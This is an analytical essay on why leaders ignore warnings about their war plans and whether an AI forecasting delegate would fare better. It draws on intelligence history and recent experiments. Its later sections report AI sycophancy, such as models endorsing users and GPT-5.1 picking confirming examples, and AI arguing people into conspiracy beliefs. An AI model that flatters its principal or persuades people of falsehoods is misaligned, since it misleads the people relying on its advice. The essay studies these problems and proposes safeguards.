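Richard Betts, who blamed leaders for most intelligence failures, found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that American military leaders had more influence on presidents when they opposed using force than when they urged it.

Leaders may be more likely to take unwelcome advice when it goes against the adviser's usual leanings, because they learn more from it. Suppose half of all war plans are bad. A hawkish general objects to 40% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones, while a dovish diplomat objects to 95% of the bad plans and 60% of the good ones. If the general objects, there is an 89% chance that the plan is bad, compared with 61% if the diplomat objects. A delegate that sometimes recommends force would therefore be more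 credible when it advises against a war than one that almost always recommends peace.

Politics probably matters as well. If a president goes to war against his generals' advice and loses, his critics can say that the generals warned him, but nobody can prove that he would have won a war he refused to fight. General Caine never told Trump that he opposed attacking Iran, so Trump could go ahead without overruling him.

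Some of the pattern could arise even if generals had no influence. If presidents turn down 70% of proposals to use force whatever their generals say, generals who oppose the proposals will get their way 70% of the time and generals who support them will get theirs 30%. To show that the objections matter, researchers would have to compare proposals that generals opposed with similar ones that they supported.

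### After the leader has committed himself

Political pressure can also make a leader attack the assessment instead of following it. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) distinguishes neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts they like, from politicization, in which they try to change what it says. He asks why they would bother to change it, since nothing obliges them to read it and they risk a scandal if anyone finds out.

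He answers that leaders need intelligence agencies to help them sell a policy when they have publicly committed to it and an important group, such as Congress, the voters or their own party, might punish them for it. Reversing course would then embarrass them, but so would a public disagreement with their own experts.

Rovner compares two episodes from Johnson's presidency. In 1964 CIA analysts rejected the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam became communist its neighbours would follow. Their conclusion undermined the main reason for fighting there, and the White House ignored it. Johnson had not yet publicly committed to escalation, and early that year only 37% of Americans were paying more than passing attention to Vietnam.

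By 1967 Lyndon Johnson was fighting a large and unpopular war in Vietnam. When the CIA calculated that the enemy might have about twice as many fighters as the military estimated, the White House pressed the agency to accept the lower figure, then cited intelligence as evidence that the war was going well.

Leaders therefore went from ignoring analysts to pressuring them after committing themselves publicly. But leaders don't necessarily accept warnings before then, since they can be committed to an idea long before they announce anything. In 1964 Johnson was free to accept the analysts' view and even privately doubted that Vietnam was worth fighting for, yet he ignored them. One possible reason is that his administration had already adopted the domino theory in a secret policy directive that March.

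Rovner's other cases are the Nixon and Ford administrations' disputes with analysts over Soviet nuclear forces, and the American and British governments' use of intelligence before the 2003 Iraq war. No leader in these cases dropped a plan for war because of an intelligence estimate. His theory is therefore better at explaining when leaders will pressure their analysts than when they will listen to them.

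The pressure can last. In an article for FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank, Rovner writes that agencies become reluctant to revisit a firm conclusion once they have published it, because they would have to admit a mistake in public. Analysts may also soften their views before anyone asks them to. The Intercept reports on a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, which concluded from interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials that agencies introduce bias mainly by censoring themselves. The study cites a 2015 survey at the US military command for the Middle East, in which over 65% of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis.

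Some leaders who ignored a warning may therefore have seen only a weak version of it. A delegate that reported honestly would fix that part of the problem. But a president trying to win over Congress would still have a reason to keep the delegate's forecast secret, or to tell officials to find a system that gave a more favorable one.

### Briefings on nuclear war

From the mid-1950s, a small, secret body called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated for the president what a nuclear war would do to the United States and its enemies. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes several of its reports, which are among the grimmest assessments any leader has received. No American president started a nuclear war, so the reports appear to have worked as warnings.

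In November 1958 Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers heard a report on a hypothetical war set in 1961. In the scenario, a Soviet attack killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and the American response killed 196 million people in the communist countries within a month. The report concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States", which a president who cared only about winning might have found encouraging.

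Eisenhower thought this was about as much destruction as the United States should plan for, and that there was a limit to what people could endure. He ordered a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union, and the record ties this order closely to the briefing. The study led to the country's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war. The assessment made him want to limit the destruction, but it also helped his government prepare to carry out a nuclear attack.

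John F. Kennedy heard his first briefing on 20 July 1961, during a crisis with the Soviet Union over Berlin. It described a war in 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. Kennedy reportedly said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive says only that the remark may have followed this briefing.

Even the subject of the meeting is in dispute. The American Prospect (1994) published a memo about the meeting, written for Vice President Johnson, and took the memo as evidence that the military had considered an American first strike. According to the National Security Archive, the report described a surprise attack by the Soviet Union. If so, it warned mainly about what an enemy might do, and only indirectly about any plan of Kennedy's. Five days after the meeting, Kennedy asked Congress for more than $3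 billion in extra military spending. He avoided a war over Berlin, but these records don't show that he would have started one without the briefing.

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* (1963), prepared for Kennedy, was closer to the kind of warning that would support the counter-case. It covered hypothetical wars between 1964 and 1968, some of which began with a pre-emptive American attack, an option that had been part of American planning for years. The subcommittee found that neither country could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

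The record here shows that Kennedy believed an unwelcome assessment of an option his own military had studied, but not that he gave up a plan because of it. His most famous act of nuclear restraint, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, came the year before he heard the assessment. He also didn't need a secret report to know that a nuclear war would be terrible.

By early 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had persuaded the government to abolish the subcommittee. He argued that this would be more efficient, but the subcommittee had also written a report he disliked.

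### Conditions worth testing

These findings suggest four conditions that might make a leader more likely to heed a warning about his own plan. All four come from past cases and experiments, so they need testing on new ones.

Advisers should probably speak before the leader commits to a plan. A fair test of this has to account for how much the leader wants the plan, because leaders may announce the plans they like best and would resist warnings about those anyway. Researchers could show officials the same assessment of an imaginary war, randomly choosing who sees it before writing down their own view and who sees it after. Some of those in the second group would also defend their view to colleagues before seeing the assessment. If timing matters, the officials who saw the assessment first should end up closer to it.

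Leaders may also be more likely to take advice that describes problems they can picture, such as the number of dead or the ships that aren't in place. Eisenhower objected to the scale of the killing even though, according to the report, his side would come out ahead. But more specific problems may be easier to solve, as Trump's shortage of ships was in early 2026. A test should therefore check both whether the leader called off the attack that week and whether he attacked within the following year.

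Leaders are probably more likely to heed a warning if nobody is offering them a more optimistic forecast, as Netanyahu did before the war with Iran. But a leader who is set on war may seek out such a forecast, so it may be a result of his determination rather than a cause. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adding an optimistic adviser to randomly chosen groups.

A leader may also need to face political damage for overriding a warning before he will heed it. Betts's findings about generals fit this, but the nuclear briefings show that the threat of such damage may not be necessary when a war would be destructive enough. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, the government long kept even the subcommittee's existence secret, so the public couldn't have punished a president for ignoring it. Rovner's work shows that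 the threat can also backfire, because a leader who expects to suffer for contradicting his advisers can try to change their advice instead of his policy.

Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and there are fewer than 16 well-documented warnings. The records of presidential meetings might provide enough cases, since they include many decisions that stopped short of war. For each warning in these records, researchers could note whether the president had already taken a position and whether anyone offered a more optimistic forecast.

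## Would a machine's warning carry more weight than a human's?

Several of the warnings that leaders ignored were easy to dismiss for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. The CIA didn't say which of its scenarios for Iran was most likely, General Caine listed dangers without opposing the war, and George Ball's colleagues could treat his objections as part of his job. Other officials softened their views to protect their careers. An AI delegate would avoid some of these weaknesses but would have others that human advisers don't.

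An AI has no career to protect, and the president can question it alone in the middle of the night without showing his doubts to people who might leak them. He can also back down from a war without anyone knowing that the AI changed his mind. If his generals talked him out of it, they would have seen him lose an argument.

It might still have factional ties, though. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, warn that an AI system will probably reflect its developers' biases, and that the best-funded agencies are likely to develop the most capable systems. If the Pentagon built the president's delegate, he might treat its forecasts as the Pentagon's opinion. The officials who maintained it would also have careers to protect.

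The delegate could show the president a scored record, which few human advisers have, but hardly any of it would concern decisions about whether to go to war. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares advice on those decisions with military codes. A navy can discover that its code has failed when the enemy acts on messages it has intercepted, but a government that goes to war on an AI's advice can't discover what would have happened if it hadn't. The president could reasonably object that a good record on other questions proves little about this war.

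### Can an AI change a firmly held belief?

An AI can also answer each of the president's objections for as long as he raises them. The best evidence that this works comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 American adults to describe a theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 81. Most of them then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and all of them rated their confidence again at the end. The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

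| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| The AI argues with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The same, but people know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The same, but presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI only informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the first version, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

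The president who thinks he has a 70% chance of winning would stay at peace only if his estimate fell to 55%. The average fall of 14.6 points would leave him at 55.4%, just high enough to attack. The comparison is rough, because confidence in a theory isn't the same as a forecast, but it suggests that such a conversation could stop some leaders and not others.

The facts in a warning seem to matter more than whether a machine delivers them. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people talked to an AI that the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a human expert. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 45% of those told they were talking to an expert later described the speaker as human, yet conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups. Costello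 and his coauthors suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. Most people can't, because nobody knows the details of every conspiracy theory. But a president can consult an expert on the Strait of Hormuz, so an AI would add less for him than it did for the participants.

A president deciding whether to go to war may also be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments. The theories in the experiments were mostly false, and there was plenty of evidence against them, but nobody can look up whether an invasion will fail. Participants who had already heard counterarguments and thought them weak changed their minds less, and a president in the last week before a war has usually heard the counterarguments.

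The effect also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect on their opinions remained. If the delegate brought the president down from 70% to 55% and his estimate drifted back at that rate, he would be at about 64% a month later and ready to attack again, so the delegate would have to repeat its warning.

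Hackenburg and his coauthors also found that the training and prompts that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A government that trained its delegate to win arguments with the president might therefore get worse forecasts.

AI can argue people into false beliefs too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four experiments, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 11.0. The AI was clearly better at reducing belief than at raising it only with that instruction. People also found the AI that supported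 the theory more collaborative and thought its arguments were better. Someone who wanted a war could set up a similar AI to persuade the president, who might well prefer it to one that argued against the war.

### Would officials trust it?

In the 2024 Taiwan wargame mentioned earlier, Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined a Chinese blockade of the island. Experts on technology and the region stood in for American leaders. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. This slowed the discussion, and the AI became "just another voice in the process".

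A slower decision gives leaders more time to consider a warning, but the experts' doubts would also have applied to advice against attacking. Some participants worried instead about too much deference. One compared an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior officials might hesitate to contradict it. The simulation can't show which of these reactions real leaders would have, since no AI gave any advice and nobody had a favourite plan to defend.

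Training may help people avoid both errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a military target. The cadets could then change their answers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Their trust in the algorithm matched its quality better than did the trust of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the task was a simple question with a right answer, and presidents rarely have the cadets' training. Trained crews can also fail under stress. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

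### Overruling an adviser that can't resign

Senior officials can politically damage a president who ignores them by resigning, testifying to Congress or talking to reporters. An AI can't resign, and a loyal one won't leak, so the president can overrule it without that risk. Betts found that generals have more influence when they oppose a war. If this is because critics could later quote them, an AI's warnings would lack that influence.

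Resignations don't reliably stop military operations either. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, resigned over the attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, and Robin Cook left the British cabinet over Iraq in 2003. Both operations went ahead. Threats to resign may matter more, but their effect is hard to see because there is little record when a leader drops a plan so that his defence minister will stay.

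The president can also change the delegate's answer without asking it to lie. Suppose he has a 70% chance of winning if a neighbouring country stays out of the war and a 20% chance if it joins. The delegate thinks there is a 40% chance that it will join, so his overall chance is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

If the president tells the delegate to assume that the neighbour stays out, it will honestly answer 70%. Trump made a similar assumption before the war with Iran, when he expected its government to give in before it could close the strait. A human adviser might keep bringing up the neighbour, or mention it to the secretary of state. The delegate can remind the president of his assumption, but he can tell it not to.

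Or he can say that he has heard the odds and wants no more objections, only a plan of attack. A faithful delegate then has a reason to keep objecting, because it is supposed to pursue his aims and a war he will probably lose works against them. But it is also supposed to act for him, which normally means doing what he asks. Honesty doesn't require it to keep objecting, because it can stay silent without deceiving him. An honest and obedient AI could therefore help plan a war that it expects him to regret.

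The president could prepare for this by ordering the delegate in January to repeat the odds before any attack, whatever he says in February. But he could still cancel that order in February. If the order were impossible to cancel, the delegate would no longer answer to him alone, and he would have a reason to switch to a system that does. The best compromise may be to let him cancel the order only in writing, so that he stays in charge but has to notice that he is cancelling it.

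Finally, a president can consult other models until one gives the answer he wants. Just Security's "permission capture" describes this practice with human advisers, but AI makes it much faster. Netanyahu had to fly to Washington, whereas a president can query ten systems in a morning.

### How much do AI systems flatter their users?

The delegate may also lean towards the president's view without any pressure from him. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that AI models endorsed what people had done in 51% of cases where human readers didn't.

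Sycophantic advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which gave them 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they had chatted than when they hadn't. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

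The chats also improved people's answers slightly when a question had a correct one. Even a version instructed to be more sycophantic didn't push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts. They also sent standard questions to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. If presidents respond the same way, a mildly flattering delegate would still bring an overconfident president closer to the truth.

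In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) got a much worse result when people relied on the AI for evidence. Their 557 participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even. People stated a guess, such as "numbers that go up by two", and the AI gave them another example that fitted the rule.

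| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 behaved much like the version told to confirm people's guesses. It could do this without saying anything false. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", 8, 10, 12 was a true example, but they learned nothing from it.

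Historical examples could mislead a president in the same way. Suppose he gives a 50% chance to the theory that bombing usually makes enemy governments collapse. If the theory is true, 80% of past campaigns should have ended in collapse, and if it is false, 40% should have. Each collapse he hears about therefore doubles the odds that the theory is true, and three raise his estimate from 50% to 89%. That reasoning is sound if the delegate picked the three campaigns at random. If it looked for cases that fitted the theory, it would have found three whether or not the theory was true, and his estimate should stay at 50%, so he should ask how the delegate chose them.

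Guessing a number rule is an abstract game with nothing at stake, so the effect may be a different size in war. But in both experiments, people became more confident after talking to the AI, including in the one where their decisions didn't improve. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to another problem, stated in its title. A president who spends months with an agreeable delegate may lose patience with the human advisers who disagree with him.

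### Would it advise him to cut his losses?

A leader may keep fighting a losing war because he has already lost so much. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether AI does the same, using OpenAI's o4-mini and a classic investment experiment. In the experiment, a company puts $10 million into one of its two divisions and, five years later, divides another $20 million between them. People tend to put more into a failing division if they chose it for the first investment. When the model made both decisions, it instead gave the division it had chosen less after bad results, an average of $4.65 million, compared with $14.41 million after good ones.

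In another version, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a second. After bad results, it opposed nearly everything he proposed. In 500 trials it never supported putting more money into the same division, which looks like the advice Lyndon Johnson needed in 1965, but it supported moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time. If the vice-president made each proposal equally often, only 53% of the model's objections would be to the bad one, so he would learn hardly more from an objection than from a devil's advocate's. After good results, the model mostly supported moving money away from the successful division, which is hard to explain as sound judgment.

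The model did escalate in some circumstances. Barkett and his coauthors told it that it was an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, with his savings and reputation tied to it, a divorce under way and a child's tuition to pay. It then gave that division 69% of the money on average. A faithful delegate that learns to see everything from the president's point of view might also take on his attachment to a failing war, so it would be safer to tell it his aims but not his personal history.

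When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they backed the failing division in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one was in charge and the other advised. However, the averages reported for that experiment are inconsistent with each other, so the size of the difference is doubtful.

The investment task is much more like deciding to send more troops into a losing war than deciding to start one. A leader who has made public threats or moved his fleet can feel committed before the first shot, but he hasn't yet suffered the losses that produce the habit of persisting. The task also provided ten years of clear financial figures and involved no enemy. In a war, persisting can make sense if withdrawal would embolden other rivals, but withdrawing investment from a company division doesn't carry that risk. The result comes from a single model, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

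### Making the warning harder to ignore

If the delegate's main weakness is that the president can overrule it in secret, it could file its forecast before he decides, along with every question he asked and every assumption he told it to make. Anyone who read the file later would see that he got his 70% by leaving out the neighbouring country. The forecast should also cover events that people can check within weeks, such as whether the enemy closes a strait, because nobody can score the decision as a whole. Just Security suggests that Congress should also compare the administration's later claims of success with updated assessments. That could help when the president has to decide whether to continue a war.

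Such a file would be valuable to enemy spies because it would list the plan's weak points. Sealing it would help, and the government could publish a short code computed from the text. The code would not reveal what the file said, but it would later prove that nobody had altered it. A harder problem is that a president who knows his questions are on record may stop asking them, because he would lose the privacy that made it easy to admit doubts to a machine.

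A stronger remedy would be to send the assessment to the cabinet or the legislature before the attack. The president could still overrule it, but other people would know, and some of them could resign or testify. However, a leaked plan for a surprise raid could get soldiers killed, and a leaked forecast of failure could encourage the enemy to hold out. Restricting the assessment to a few people reduces that danger, and American presidents can already limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. But the fewer people who see the warning, the easier it is to ignore. Wider circulation would also give the president a motive to change the assessment, as Johnson's White House did with the CIA's count of enemy fighters. Just Security concedes that its own proposals wouldn't stop a president who was determined to act, and that oversight could become a partisan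 weapon.

A warning from several independent systems would be harder to tamper with. The drawback, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), is that disagreement becomes more visible as the panel grows, even though the majority becomes more reliable. If a plan is bad and each system independently has an 80% chance of recognising this, a larger panel is more likely to have a majority against the plan, but also more likely to include a system that sees nothing wrong with it.

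| Number of systems | Chance that the majority rejects the plan | Chance that at least one approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 49% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 11 | 99% | 91% |

Consulting eleven AI systems and following the majority should help a president find the right answer, but if he only wants permission to act, he will almost certainly find at least one system that supports him. The panel restrains him only if he has agreed beforehand to follow the majority. Even then, a close vote may not help much. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from five AIs became uncertain and made worse decisions when the AIs split almost evenly.

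Real systems are also less independent than those in the table, because they learn from much of the same text. If all eleven made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 80% of the time, no better than a single system. Letting them confer can create agreement without adding knowledge. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), three different models consulted one another on medical questions. Their unanimous answers afterward were right 73.5% of the time, hardly better than the 72.7% for three copies of one model. The paper recommends recording each model's answer before any discussion, which would also make sense for a war council.

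The most ambitious remedy is to share the assessment with the adversary, since a forecast that both sides believe can make a deal possible when a private one might not. But the adversary would distrust any forecast the president chose to send because, as Fearon argued, countries gain by exaggerating their strength. If the president routinely shared every assessment, the adversary could treat a missing one as a sign of weakness, but few governments would accept such a rule during a crisis.

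The two governments could instead run one system together. Each would be tempted to feed it false data about its own forces, or to study it to learn which moves would most raise its estimate of the risk. A joint system would be most likely to work on questions where neither side has much to hide, such as how closing a strait would affect both economies or how many people a nuclear exchange would kill. If both sides came to expect a more damaging war, they might settle even if they still disagreed about who would win.
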